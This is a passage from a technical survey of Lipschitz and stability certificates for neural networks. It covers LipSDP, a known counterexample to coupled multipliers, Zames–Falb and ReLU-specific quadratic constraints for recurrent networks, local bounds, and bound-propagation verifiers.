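In *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024) add these inequalities to the one-neuron version $w_i(v_i - w_i) \ge 0$, which holds if $\sigma(0) = 0$. The sum has the form $w^\top Q(v - w) \ge 0$, where the off-diagonal entries of $Q$ are at most zero and every row and column has a non-negative sum. Such matrices are called doubly hyperdominant. An older rearrangement inequality extends the result to non-symmetric $Q$, and the inequality doesn't hold for any larger class of $Q$ across all slope-restricted functions through the origin.

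The 2019 paper by Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, whose method goes by the name LipSDP, used coupled multipliers of this kind on differences. That would require

$$(\Delta w_i - \Delta w_j)\big(\Delta v_i - \Delta v_j - (\Delta w_i - \Delta w_j)\big) \ge 0 ,$$

which is false. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, disproved it with two ReLUs. Let the inputs of the two neurons be $(0, 1)$ in one run and $(-1.5, 0)$ in the other. The outputs are $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$, so $\Delta v = (1.5, 1)$ and $\Delta w = (0, 1)$. The left-hand side is

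$$(0-1)\big((1.5 - 1) - (0 - 1)\big) = -1.5 .$$

The matrix form doubles this value to −3. The paper gives −2, but only the sign matters. The inequality fails because the first neuron moved along the flat part of the graph and the second moved along the steep part. Although each pair $(v_i, w_i)$ lies on the graph of $\sigma$, the pairs $(\Delta v_i, \Delta w_i)$ need not lie on the graph of any single increasing function.

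A false constraint can produce an absurd certificate. Pauli and colleagues give a network with two tanh neurons that imitates a cosine, which simplifies to

$$f(u) = \tanh(u+1) - \tanh(u-1) - 0.5 .$$

Its output falls from 1.02 at $u = 0$ to −0.03 at $u = \pi/2$, and its steepest slope is about 0.93. Both neurons receive the same input difference, $\Delta v_1 = \Delta v_2 = \Delta u$, and the output difference is $\Delta y = \Delta w_1 - \Delta w_2$. The coupled inequality then becomes $-\Delta y^2 \ge 0$, which falsely implies that the output never changes. The solver therefore accepts any Lipschitz bound, however small.

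With a diagonal $T$ and both multipliers equal to 1, the same network has a correct certificate that fits on one line:

$$\Delta y^2 - \Delta u^2 + 2\Delta w_1(\Delta u - \Delta w_1) + 2\Delta w_2(\Delta u - \Delta w_2) = -(\Delta u - \Delta w_1 - \Delta w_2)^2 \le 0 .$$

The two middle terms are non-negative, so $|\Delta y| \le |\Delta u|$ and the Lipschitz bound is 1. Multiplying the norms of the two weight matrices gives a bound of 2.

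The counterexample invalidates only the most accurate of the three versions of LipSDP. The other two, which remain valid, use diagonal multipliers, with one per neuron or, to reduce computation, one per layer. Later work has mostly kept to diagonal multipliers. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) uses a diagonal $T$ and explicitly cites the counterexample as the reason.

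### What a correct coupling can add

Some constraints that couple the differences of several neurons are true. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, at first conjectured that the diagonal constraints were the only ones, and then found

$$(\Delta v_1 - \Delta v_2)^2 + 2\,\Delta w_1\,\Delta w_2 \ge 0 .$$

If $\Delta v_1$ and $\Delta v_2$ have the same sign, so do $\Delta w_1$ and $\Delta w_2$, and both terms are non-negative. If the signs differ, $\Delta w_1\Delta w_2$ is at least $\Delta v_1\Delta v_2$, because neither output difference exceeds its input difference in size. The left-hand side is then at least $\Delta v_1^2 + \Delta v_2^2$.

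Vahedi Noori and colleagues also described every incremental quadratic constraint that a layer of $n$ ReLUs satisfies. The description consists of $4^n$ matrix conditions, one for each pair of on/off patterns in the two runs. They tested it on a network with three inputs, hidden layers of two ReLUs and one ReLU, and two outputs:

| Method | Lipschitz bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 2.53 | – |
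| Diagonal multipliers | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| Diagonal multipliers and the new coupling | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| Complete set (64 conditions) | 1.1817 | 3.6 s |

The largest ratio among ten million random pairs of inputs was 1.1817, so the last bound is exact to the digits given. The new coupling alone did not improve the bound in this example. The complete set has $4^n$ conditions, too many for a network of practical size, but it is useful for showing how much looser the diagonal version is, about 6% here.

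The complete set is tighter only because it avoids the loss that the S-procedure incurs when it combines several constraints. The particular shape of ReLU does not contribute to the improvement. For any slope $s$ between 0 and 1, the inputs $s - 1$ and $s$ give $\Delta v = 1$ and $\Delta w = s$. If the two runs may start anywhere, the neurons of a layer can therefore show any combination of these slopes, as if each had its own activation function. Knowing that the neurons share one activation function therefore does not help tighten a constraint on differences.

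### Linking time steps

A recurrent network applies the same activation function at every step, so the values of one neuron at times $t$ and $t-1$ are again two points on one graph. A proof about a single trajectory can use this. Write $r_t = v_t - w_t$ for the part of the input that the activation function removes. Both $w$ and $r$ are non-decreasing functions of $v$. If $\sigma(0) = 0$, the quantity

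$$H(v) = \int_0^v \sigma(s)\,\big(1 - \sigma'(s)\big)\,ds$$

is never negative. Between two steps it changes by the integral of $\sigma$ over the change in $r$. Because $\sigma$ is non-decreasing, using its final value $w_t$ throughout can only make that integral larger, so

$$w_t\,(r_t - r_{t-1}) \ge H(v_t) - H(v_{t-1}) .$$

Now add up all the steps from 0 to $T$, with $v_{-1} = 0$. The right-hand sides cancel in pairs and leave $H(v_T) \ge 0$. A mixture of this result with the simpler fact $w_t r_t \ge 0$ gives, for any $h$ between 0 and 1,

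$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} w_t\,(r_t - h\,r_{t-1}) \ge 0 .$$

This is an off-by-one IQC. The sum up to any time $T$ is nonnegative, although individual terms may be negative. At $h = 0$, the constraint no longer links time steps and reduces to the static one.

Zames–Falb multipliers extend the idea to several steps, backwards and forwards in time. O'Shea proposed them in the 1960s, and Zames and Falb put them on a firm footing. The constraint becomes

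$$\sum_{t} w_t \sum_{i} m_i\, r_{t-i} \ge 0, \qquad m_i \le 0 \text{ for } i \ne 0, \qquad \sum_i m_i \ge 0 .$$

For an odd activation function such as tanh, the weights $m_i$ with $i \neq 0$ may also be positive, as long as their absolute values add up to less than $m_0$. *Convex searches for discrete-time Zames-Falb multipliers* (Carrasco, Heath and colleagues, 2018) shows how to search for good weights by computer.

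The gain in accuracy can be large. Heath and Carrasco (2024), in *Multiplier analysis of Lurye systems with power signals*, study a loop that amounts to a recurrent network with one neuron and two states. Its activation function is the clipped line $\mathrm{sat}$ of the previous section:

$$w_t = \mathrm{sat}(p_t + u_t), \qquad p_{t+1} = 0.5\,p_t - g\,(2w_t + 0.92\,w_{t-1}) .$$

At feedback strength $g = 0.6$, a static multiplier bounds the ordinary gain by 16.3, and an off-by-one multiplier with $h = 0.66$ lowers this bound to 4.2. At $g = 0.8$, no static multiplier gives a bound, but an off-by-one multiplier with $h = 0.85$ gives 12.9. At $g = 1$, a proof needs a positive weight, which the symmetry of $\mathrm{sat}$ allows, and the bound is 31.3.

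### Why these links fail in Lipschitz proofs

The bound at $g = 1$ is correct, but it is not a Lipschitz bound. Heath and Carrasco run the network twice with a constant input of 2.7, starting the input at step 1 in one run and step 2 in the other, so the input sequences differ by 2.7 at a single step. In both runs the output settles into a cycle of three values, about 1, 1 and −0.97, but one run lags a step behind the other, so the outputs stay almost 2 apart on two steps out of three. An incremental gain of 31.3 would keep the combined output difference below 85. The difference passes 85 in fewer than 3,000 steps and grows without bound, so no finite incremental gain exists.

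An activation function is incrementally positive, which here means that $\sum_t \Delta w_t\,\Delta r_t \ge 0$ for any two input sequences. Kulkarni and Safonov established long ago that multipliers linking time steps do not, in general, preserve this property, as Heath, Das and Carrasco (2025) recount in *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities*.

The ReLU numbers that refuted the coupled version of LipSDP confirm it. Read the two neurons as two time steps of one neuron, so that the input sequence is $0, 1$ in one run and $-1.5, 0$ in the other. Then $\Delta w = (0,1)$ and $\Delta r = (1.5, 0)$, and the off-by-one sum for the differences is

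$$0\cdot 1.5 + 1\cdot(0 - 1.5\,h) = -1.5\,h .$$

It is negative for every $h > 0$. In a proof about differences, coupling one neuron across time is therefore the same mistake as coupling neurons across a layer. *Incremental Gain Computation and Regulation of Discrete-time Positive Luré Systems* (2025) also warns that Zames–Falb-type multipliers can yield invalid certificates in the incremental setting. A proof of contraction or incremental gain can safely use diagonal multipliers applied separately at each step.

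Zames–Falb multipliers still give some guarantees for inputs that do not die out. Heath, Das and Carrasco show that, if the proof does not rely on symmetry, each constant input leads to one steady output, and small lasting noise around that input causes only small lasting noise around that output. The bound of 12.9 at $g = 0.8$ also holds unchanged in this setting. This may be enough robustness for a recurrent network that runs near a fixed operating point. With a periodic input, however, the response can have a longer period than the input and can apparently be chaotic. A subclass of the multipliers rules this out for a given period, but it does so for all periods only where a static multiplier would already prove incremental stability.

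### Constraints specific to ReLU

Proofs about one trajectory can also use the exact shape of ReLU. Its output $w$ is never negative and never below the input $v$, and $w(v - w)$ is exactly zero. For any two neurons $i$ and $j$, products of non-negative quantities give further constraints:

$$w_i w_j \ge 0, \qquad (w_i - v_i)(w_j - v_j) \ge 0, \qquad w_i(w_j - v_j) \ge 0 .$$

None of this holds for differences. For example, one output may rise while another falls, which makes $\Delta w_i\,\Delta w_j$ negative. The results below therefore concern stability and ordinary gain.

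Ebihara, Waki and colleagues (2022) combined constraints of this type with Zames–Falb multipliers in *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Multipliers*. A matrix $Q$ is copositive if $x^\top Q x \ge 0$ for every vector $x$ with no negative entries, which is a weaker condition than having no negative eigenvalues.

Copositive matrices also describe the complete set of constraints on the values of a ReLU layer, which Vahedi Noori and colleagues derived together with the incremental set. Once we fix which of the $n$ neurons are on, $v$ and $w$ are both linear functions of the absolute values $|v_1|,\dots,|v_n|$, which can be any non-negative numbers. The constraint therefore holds for this pattern exactly when a certain $n \times n$ matrix is copositive. There is one such condition per pattern, $2^n in all. Only ReLU and its mirror image $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-v)$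 satisfy every constraint in the set. Quadratic constraints cannot distinguish the two, because a quadratic expression keeps its value when all signs flip.

Testing whether a matrix is copositive is hard. The usual substitute is to require the matrix to be a sum of two matrices, one without negative eigenvalues and one without negative entries, which is equivalent for matrices up to 4×4. In an example with four states and four ReLUs, Vahedi Noori and colleagues scaled the feedback through the ReLUs by a factor. Earlier ReLU constraints prove stability up to a factor of about 0.70, and the complete set up to 1.10. Computing 20 gain bounds took 17.5 seconds with the earlier constraints and 22.1 seconds with the complete set, though the time for the complete set would grow much faster with the number of neurons.

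Two later papers link the ReLU constraints across time. The 2024 stability paper had already done this in blocks. It merges $N$ consecutive steps into one large step and treats the $N$ copies of each neuron as separate neurons, so no constraint links the end of one block to the start of the next. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, instead use a sliding window for a single ReLU. Their example is Heath and Carrasco's loop, with ReLU in place of $\mathrm{sat}$ and no input. The table gives the largest feedback strength $g$ for which each method proves stability.

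| Constraints | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, sliding window | 0.650 | 1.455 | 169.7 | 221.2 |
| ReLU, blocks | 0.652 | 0.652 | 1.173 | 2.216 |
| Slope restriction, sliding window | 0.650 | 0.909 | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Slope restriction, blocks | 0.652 | 0.652 | 0.807 | 0.848 |

The large jump to 169.7 is correct, because with ReLU this loop is stable for every positive $g$. The feedback can only lower $v$, so a positive $v$ at least halves at each step or turns negative. Once $v$ is negative, the neuron's output stays at zero and $v$ decays to zero. Proofs that use only the slope restriction fail to show this because they must also cover every other function with slopes between 0 and 1.

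Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, extend the sliding window to several ReLUs. The window covers the present step and the previous $N$ steps, where $N$ is the filter horizon. Their example is a recurrent network with two ReLUs, four states, two inputs and one output. The entries are upper bounds on the ordinary gain, and the block method uses blocks of $N + 1$ steps.

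| Constraints | $N=0$ | $N=1$ | $N=2$ | $N=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, sliding window | 4.017 | 1.554 | 1.300 | 1.136 |
| ReLU, blocks | 4.017 | 3.761 | 3.410 | 2.357 |
| Slope restriction, sliding window | 14.22 | 1.787 | 1.698 | 1.698 |
| Slope restriction, blocks | 14.22 | 8.910 | 6.473 | 3.308 |

A single pulse at the first input passes through its ReLU to the output at full size and has no later effect on the output, so the true gain is at least 1. The best bound is therefore at most 14% too high, whereas the static slope restriction gives a bound more than 12 times as large as the best one. Most of the improvement comes from the first extra time step. A longer window can never worsen the optimal bound, because the solver can set the additional multipliers to zero. No computation took longer than 1.4 seconds, but this network has only two ReLUs, so the timings give little indication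 of the running time for hundreds.

### Activations that mix neurons

Some networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound use activation functions that act on groups of neurons rather than on each neuron separately. MaxMin returns the larger of two inputs first and the smaller second, and GroupSort sorts larger groups in the same way. The one-neuron constraint fails for both. For example, if the inputs of MaxMin change from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$, the first output rises by 1 while the first input stays the same, so $\Delta w_1(\Delta v_1 - \Delta w_1) = -1$.

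Two other facts can take its place. Sorting never increases the distance between two vectors, and it leaves the sum of the entries unchanged. For one pair this gives

$$\lambda\big(\|\Delta v\|^2 - \|\Delta w\|^2\big) + \gamma\big((\Delta v_1 + \Delta v_2)^2 - (\Delta w_1 + \Delta w_2)^2\big) \ge 0 ,$$

with $\lambda \ge 0$ and $\gamma$ of either sign. The constraint couples neurons and is still valid for differences, so it can go straight into a Lipschitz proof.

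MaxMin is simpler than ReLU for constraints on the values of a single run. It either leaves a pair of entries unchanged or swaps them, which is a reflection. Vahedi Noori and colleagues show that two ordinary matrix inequalities, one for each case, describe all the quadratic constraints it satisfies, without copositive matrices. The same holds for any Householder activation, which leaves vectors on one side of a plane through the origin unchanged and reflects those on the other side across the plane.

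## Lipschitz certificates for feedforward networks

The diagonal constraint of the previous section, $\Delta w^\top T(\Delta v - \Delta w) \ge 0$, is enough to bound the Lipschitz constant of a feedforward network with semidefinite programming. Fazlyab and colleagues did this in LipSDP, and most later certificates for feedforward networks refine their method. The baseline to improve on is the product of the norms of the weight matrices.

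### Deriving the condition for one hidden layer

Let $f(u) = W^1\sigma(W^0u + b^0) + b^1$, and feed it two inputs that differ by $\Delta u$. The offsets cancel in the differences, so $\Delta v = W^0\Delta u$ and $\Delta y = W^1\Delta w$. The claim to prove is

$$\|W^1\Delta w\|^2 - \rho\,\|\Delta u\|^2 \le 0 ,$$

which makes $\sqrt\rho$ a Lipschitz bound. For an arbitrary $\Delta w$ the claim is false, since $\Delta w$ could be huge while $\Delta u$ is tiny. The S-procedure brings in what the activation functions guarantee. Add twice the diagonal constraint (the factor 2 only tidies the matrix) and ask for

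$$\|W^1\Delta w\|^2 - \rho\,\|\Delta u\|^2 + 2\,\Delta w^\top T\,(W^0\Delta u - \Delta w) \le 0 \quad\text{for all } \Delta u, \Delta w .$$

In the real network the added term is never negative, so the claim follows. The left-hand side is a quadratic form in $\Delta u$ and $\Delta w$. It is never positive exactly when

$$\begin{bmatrix} -\rho I & W^{0\top}T \\ T W^0 & W^{1\top}W^1 - 2T \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 ,$$

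where $\preceq 0$ means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The weights are known numbers. The unknowns are $\rho$ and the multipliers on the diagonal of $T$, and both enter linearly, so this is an LMI. LipSDP minimises $\rho$ subject to it. Meeting the condition is sufficient for a bound but not necessary, and therefore, as *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) points out, the minimum is in general not the Lipschitz constant itself.

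The minimum is never worse than the product of norms. Set every multiplier to $\tau = \|W^1\|^2$ and use $2\,\Delta w^\top W^0\Delta u \le \|\Delta w\|^2 + \|W^0\Delta u\|^2$. The left-hand side above is then at most

$$\|W^1\Delta w\|^2 - \tau\|\Delta w\|^2 + \tau\|W^0\Delta u\|^2 - \rho\|\Delta u\|^2 \;\le\; \big(\|W^1\|^2\|W^0\|^2 - \rho\big)\|\Delta u\|^2 ,$$

so $\rho = (\|W^0\|\,\|W^1\|)^2$ always satisfies the LMI. The minimum over all multipliers can therefore only match this value or fall below it.

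### Two neurons, worked by hand

The network $f(u) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(u-1)$ is a ramp. It stays at 0 up to $u=0$, climbs with slope 1 to the value 1, and stays there, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The weights are $W^0 = (1,1)^\top$ and $W^1 = (1,-1)$. Each has norm $\sqrt2$, so their product is 2. The LMI reads

$$\begin{bmatrix} -\rho & \lambda_1 & \lambda_2 \\ \lambda_1 & 1-2\lambda_1 & -1 \\ \lambda_2 & -1 & 1-2\lambda_2 \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

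At $\rho = \lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$ the matrix equals $-qq^\top$ with $q = (1,-1,-1)^\top$, and its eigenvalues are −3, 0 and 0. LipSDP therefore gives a bound of 1, which is the true Lipschitz constant. The weights are those of the tanh network from the previous section, and the same certificate works because it depends on the activation function only through its slope limits.

The improvement comes from monotonicity. When the input rises, neither neuron's output can fall, so the two contributions partly cancel. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) isolates this effect in $\sigma(pu) - \sigma(qu)$ with $p > q > 0$. The best Lipschitz bound is $p + q$ if we know only that the slopes of $\sigma$ lie between −1 and 1, but it drops to $p$ if we know they lie between 0 and 1.

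Now flip one sign. The network $f(u) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$ equals $u$ everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is again 1. The first-layer weights are now $(1,-1)^\top$, and the LMI becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix} -\rho & \lambda_1 & -\lambda_2 \\ \lambda_1 & 1-2\lambda_1 & -1 \\ -\lambda_2 & -1 & 1-2\lambda_2 \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

With $\rho = 4$ and both multipliers equal to 2, the eigenvalues are 0, −4 and −6, which proves a bound of $\sqrt4 = 2$. No choice of multipliers can prove a smaller bound, because the differences $\Delta u = 1$, $\Delta w_1 = 1$, $\Delta w_2 = -1$ satisfy both slope constraints and give $\Delta y = 2$. These differences correspond to both neurons being on at the same time. In the actual network, one neuron is on exactly when the other is off, but the two separate slope constraints don't encode this.

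For any network with one input, one output and one hidden layer, the answer has a simple form. Multiply each neuron's incoming weight by its outgoing weight, add up the positive products to get $P$, and add up the sizes of the negative ones to get $N$. LipSDP returns the larger of $P$ and $N$. It cannot return less, because the slope limits permit one group to have slope 1 while the other has slope 0. A Schur complement and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality show that suitable multipliers reach this value. The rule makes it easy to compare more examples:

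| Network | True constant | LipSDP | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(u-1)$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(u+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-u)$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $0.01\,\mathrm{ReLU}(100u) + 100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.01u)$ | 2 | 2 | 10,000 |

The first two networks differ only in an offset, and so do the third and fourth. Offsets do not appear in the LMI, so LipSDP must return the same bound for both networks in a pair, and that bound equals the larger of their two true constants. Kuang and colleagues show that this limit is general by constructing ReLU and tanh networks with $d$ hidden neurons in which changing only the offsets can move the true constant anywhere between 0 and a multiple of $d$. In a deep network, the overestimate can multiply from layer to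 layer.

The last row shows that the norm product depends on how the weights are scaled. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(cv) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ for positive $c$, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the function unchanged, but it can make the product of the norms arbitrarily large. LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron gives the same bound for every such scaling.

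### Many layers

With more layers, the proof adds one constraint per neuron in every layer. For two hidden layers the condition is

$$\begin{bmatrix} -\rho I & W^{0\top}T_1 & 0 \\ T_1W^0 & -2T_1 & W^{1\top}T_2 \\ 0 & T_2W^1 & W^{2\top}W^2 - 2T_2 \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 ,$$

and each further layer adds one row and one column of blocks. In the stacked notation of the first section, the general condition is

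$$\begin{bmatrix} -\rho I & D_{12}^\top T \\ TD_{12} & D_{21}^\top D_{21} + TD_{11} + D_{11}^\top T - 2T \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

The matrix has one row for each input and each hidden neuron. It contains all the multipliers, so the solver can trade slack between layers, which a layer-by-layer product cannot do. The argument for the norm product carries over one layer at a time, so the optimal bound is at least as tight as the norm product.

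The version derived here is LipSDP-Neuron, which uses one multiplier per neuron. LipSDP-Layer uses one per layer, so it needs less computation but lacks LipSDP-Neuron's protection against bad scaling.

### The experiments of 2019

The first tests ran on a nine-core machine with 16 GB of memory. For a single hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds with 500 neurons, 82 seconds with 1,500 and 735 seconds with 3,000, so doubling the width from 1,500 multiplied the time by about nine. LipSDP-Layer took 473 seconds with 3,000 neurons. The deepest network had 500 layers of 100 neurons, 50,000 in all, and bounding it took about 12 minutes with one multiplier per neuron and 4 with one per layer. For that network, Fazlyab and colleagues bounded pieces of five layers separately and multiplied the results. The product is a valid bound, but it ignores cancellation between layers at each cut, as the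 norm product does at every layer boundary.

LipSDP-Neuron was tested on networks with five hidden layers, each trained to classify MNIST handwritten digits with more than 97% test accuracy. Its upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant were lower than the values from the two other methods that could then handle more than two hidden layers. Of those two, Combettes and Pesquet's method takes time exponential in the number of layers, and Scaman and Virmaux's relies on a greedy search that may return too small a number. For a random network of 100 layers, Kuang and colleagues read from the 2019 results that LipSDP's bound was more than $10^{20}$ times smaller than the norm product.

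The 2019 paper also reports that its bounds nearly coincide with the true constant, but its evidence for this is weaker than it looks. It compares the bounds with $\|W^\ell\cdots W^1W^0\|$, the norm of the multiplied-out weights, which it treats as a lower limit on the true constant. This is correct for tanh networks without offsets, because every slope equals 1 at the zero input. For ReLU networks, the norm can exceed the true constant, as in the second worked example, where the multiplied-out weights give $1\cdot1 + (-1)(-1) = 2$ but the true constant is 1. For any network, however, a method that uses only the fact that slopes lie between 0 and 1 cannot give a bound below this norm, since it has to allow for all slopes being 1. LipSDP's bounds were close to the norm, so slope limits alone could not have improved them much.

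### The position in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mainly tried to reduce computing time. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, used the many zero blocks in the LMI to replace it with an equivalent set of smaller ones. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) review later methods in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*. EP-LipSDP rewrites the problem in terms of eigenvalues without changing the optimum, which allows it to use simpler, gradient-type algorithms that need much less memory. ECLipsE chooses the multipliers one layer at a time by solving a small SDP for each layer. Its memory use does not grow with depth, and its bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's. ECLipsE-Fast replaces the small SDPs with a formula, which makes it faster but usually gives looser bounds.

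The norm product is still useful. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) ranks LipSDP as the least conservative bound with a polynomial-time guarantee, but notes that the whole LipSDP family still scales much worse than multiplying norms. Kuang and colleagues question how much of the improvement over the norm product requires an SDP. On an MNIST network with three layers of width 100, the norm product was 26.78, and ECLipsE lowered the bound to 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. They then searched for the neuron scaling, as in the last row of the table above, that gives the smallest norm product. This gave 21.94 in 31 seconds, more than half the improvement in about a tenth of the time. For networks trained with an adaptive optimiser, the common choice today, they found that the remaining gap nearly disappears. If that holds widely, a good part of the looseness attributed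 to the norm product comes from badly scaled weights.

### Local certificates

All the bounds so far hold for every pair of inputs. A certificate for one image only needs a bound for pairs within some region around that image. Putting the previous section's local slope limits, which hold only inside that region, into the LMI gives a local Lipschitz bound. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$ on inputs between 0.5 and 1.5, the first neuron is always on and the second always off, and the bound drops from 2 to exactly 1. On any interval with 0 in its interior, each neuron is on for some inputs and off for others, and the bound stays at 2.

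Hashemi and colleagues tried this on an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 ReLUs. Around one image of the digit 1, the local bound was 6.75, compared with a global bound of 14.38. The local bound depends on the size of the region, and the certified radius depends on the bound, so they used bisection to find where the region's radius equals the certified radius.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) finds the intervals and computes the Lipschitz bound in one pass through the network. At each layer, the method already has a Lipschitz bound from the network's input to each neuron's input. Suppose this bound is 3 for a ReLU whose input at the centre of the region is 0.8. In a ball of radius 0.1, the ReLU's input stays between 0.5 and 1.1, so the neuron is always on and both slope limits are 1. In a ball of radius 0.3, the input may be anywhere from −0.1 to 1.7, so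 the slope limits remain 0 and 1. The method then uses these limits in the calculation for the next layer. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower slope limits can never raise the optimal LipSDP bound.

The local Lipschitz constant on a ball is at least the norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, at the ball's centre. Comparing the certified bound with this norm therefore shows how far the bound could be from the true constant. The comparison used a random network with 30 layers of 128 leaky ReLUs, which have slope 0.01 instead of 0 for negative inputs. The Jacobian norm at the centre was 0.0015, and the norm product was $3.07\times10^{10}$, about thirteen orders of magnitude larger. As the ball's radius shrank from 5 to 0.00032, the certified bound fell by many orders of magnitude and approached the Jacobian norm. The bound dropped steeply at radius 1/25 with one multiplier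 per neuron and at 1/125 with one per layer.

Agreement is expected at a small enough radius, because once each neuron stays either active or inactive throughout the ball, the network is linear there and the calculation has nothing to overestimate. The informative result is the radius at which agreement begins, and 1/25 is respectable for a network of this depth. But the network had five inputs and random weights, and it was extremely flat around the chosen point, so the thirteen orders of magnitude do not transfer to trained networks.

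The comparison with LipSDP calls for similar caution. On random networks of up to 70 layers and 120 neurons per layer, the full LipSDP exceeded the one-hour time limit, and Xu and Sivaranjani compared their method with LipSDP split into ten-layer pieces. At similar running times, their most accurate bound was smaller by a factor of more than $10^7$ in one case and $10^9$ in another. But their bound covered only a ball of radius 1, while the split LipSDP bound covered all inputs, so some of the difference is due to how flat the function is on that ball.

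Xu and Sivaranjani's MNIST test gives a better idea of the practical gain. For a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained to keep its Jacobian small, the norm product was 236. The local bounds gave certified radii that were on average 6.14 times as large as those from the product. They also compared this network with one trained normally. At every radius tested, the first network had the lower average bound and fewer attacks on it succeeded, so the bound ranks the two networks correctly.

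### Other norms and particular inputs

A common objection to the global Euclidean bound is that it answers a question few users ask. Many studies of adversarial examples limit the change to each pixel, which amounts to the max norm, $\|\Delta u\|_\infty = \max_i|\Delta u_i|$. The Euclidean length of a perturbation can exceed its max norm by a factor of up to $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels the factor is 28. Two simple functions show what the conversion hides:

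$$f_A(u) = u_1, \qquad f_B(u) = \tfrac{1}{28}(u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_{784}) .$$

Both have Euclidean Lipschitz constant 1. If every pixel may change by up to 0.1, the first output changes by at most 0.1 and the second by up to 2.8. The Euclidean constant alone gives a bound of 2.8 for both. Luo and colleagues therefore define a separate constant for each pair of input and output norms. LipSDP extends easily to weighted Euclidean norms, which count some inputs more than others, but the max norm has no such quadratic form.

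In Hashemi and colleagues' example, the certified change per pixel after the conversion is 0.028 with the global bound and 0.059 with the local one. The training target was 0.05, so for this image only the local certificate confirms that the target was met.

The complaint about particular inputs has a similar basis, since a global constant is the steepest slope anywhere, including regions where no real image lies. How much this loosens the bound is less clear. Tsuzuku and colleagues, as the first section reported, put the loss from using one constant for all inputs at a factor of only 1.13, whereas Hashemi and colleagues tightened their bound by a factor of 2.1 by computing it locally. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a ratio of estimated true slopes and the second is a ratio of proven bounds. A local bound also removes slack from the proof by settling the state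 of neurons that the global LMI has to leave open.

### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

Another family of verifiers does not use the Lipschitz constant. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe its leading member, alpha-beta-CROWN, in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. The program proves that $F(u) > 0$ for all $u in a box, which is given by an interval for each input. For a classifier, $F$ is the score of the predicted class minus the score of another class, and the box contains all images within a given change per pixel. The max norm measures this change directly, so no factor of $\sqrt n$ arises.

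The program first encloses each activation function between two straight lines, valid on the interval that the neuron's input can reach. It then passes these lines through the network to get a single linear lower bound on $F$, whose minimum over the box has a one-line formula. If the minimum is positive, the proof is complete. If not, the second stage, branch-and-bound, splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part, where the lines fit better. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once.

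The identity network shows the difference in accuracy. For $v$ between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ is at least 0 and at most $(v+1)/2$. Hence

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-u) \;\ge\; 0 - \frac{1-u}{2} = \frac{u-1}{2} \;\ge\; -1 \qquad\text{for } -1 \le u \le 1 ,$$

which is exact, without any splitting. The LipSDP bound of 2, applied from the centre where the output is 0, guarantees only −2. Offsets matter in this calculation, because they determine which interval each neuron's input can reach, and they are just the information missing from the global LMI.

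The two approaches also scale differently. One pass of bound propagation takes a modest multiple of the computation needed to evaluate the network, and it works on any computation made of standard operations, including residual networks and transformers. LipSDP needs a matrix with a row for every neuron, and in the 2019 tests, handling 3,000 neurons in one piece took 12 minutes. The layer-by-layer methods can handle larger networks but still solve matrix problems as wide as the layers. The branch-and-bound verifier can fail because it has too many parts to check. Halving every side of a box with two inputs makes four boxes, but with 784 inputs it makes about $10^{236}$, so the method depends on settling most of the region with few splits. Bound propagation is usually the stronger tool for robustness around one given image.

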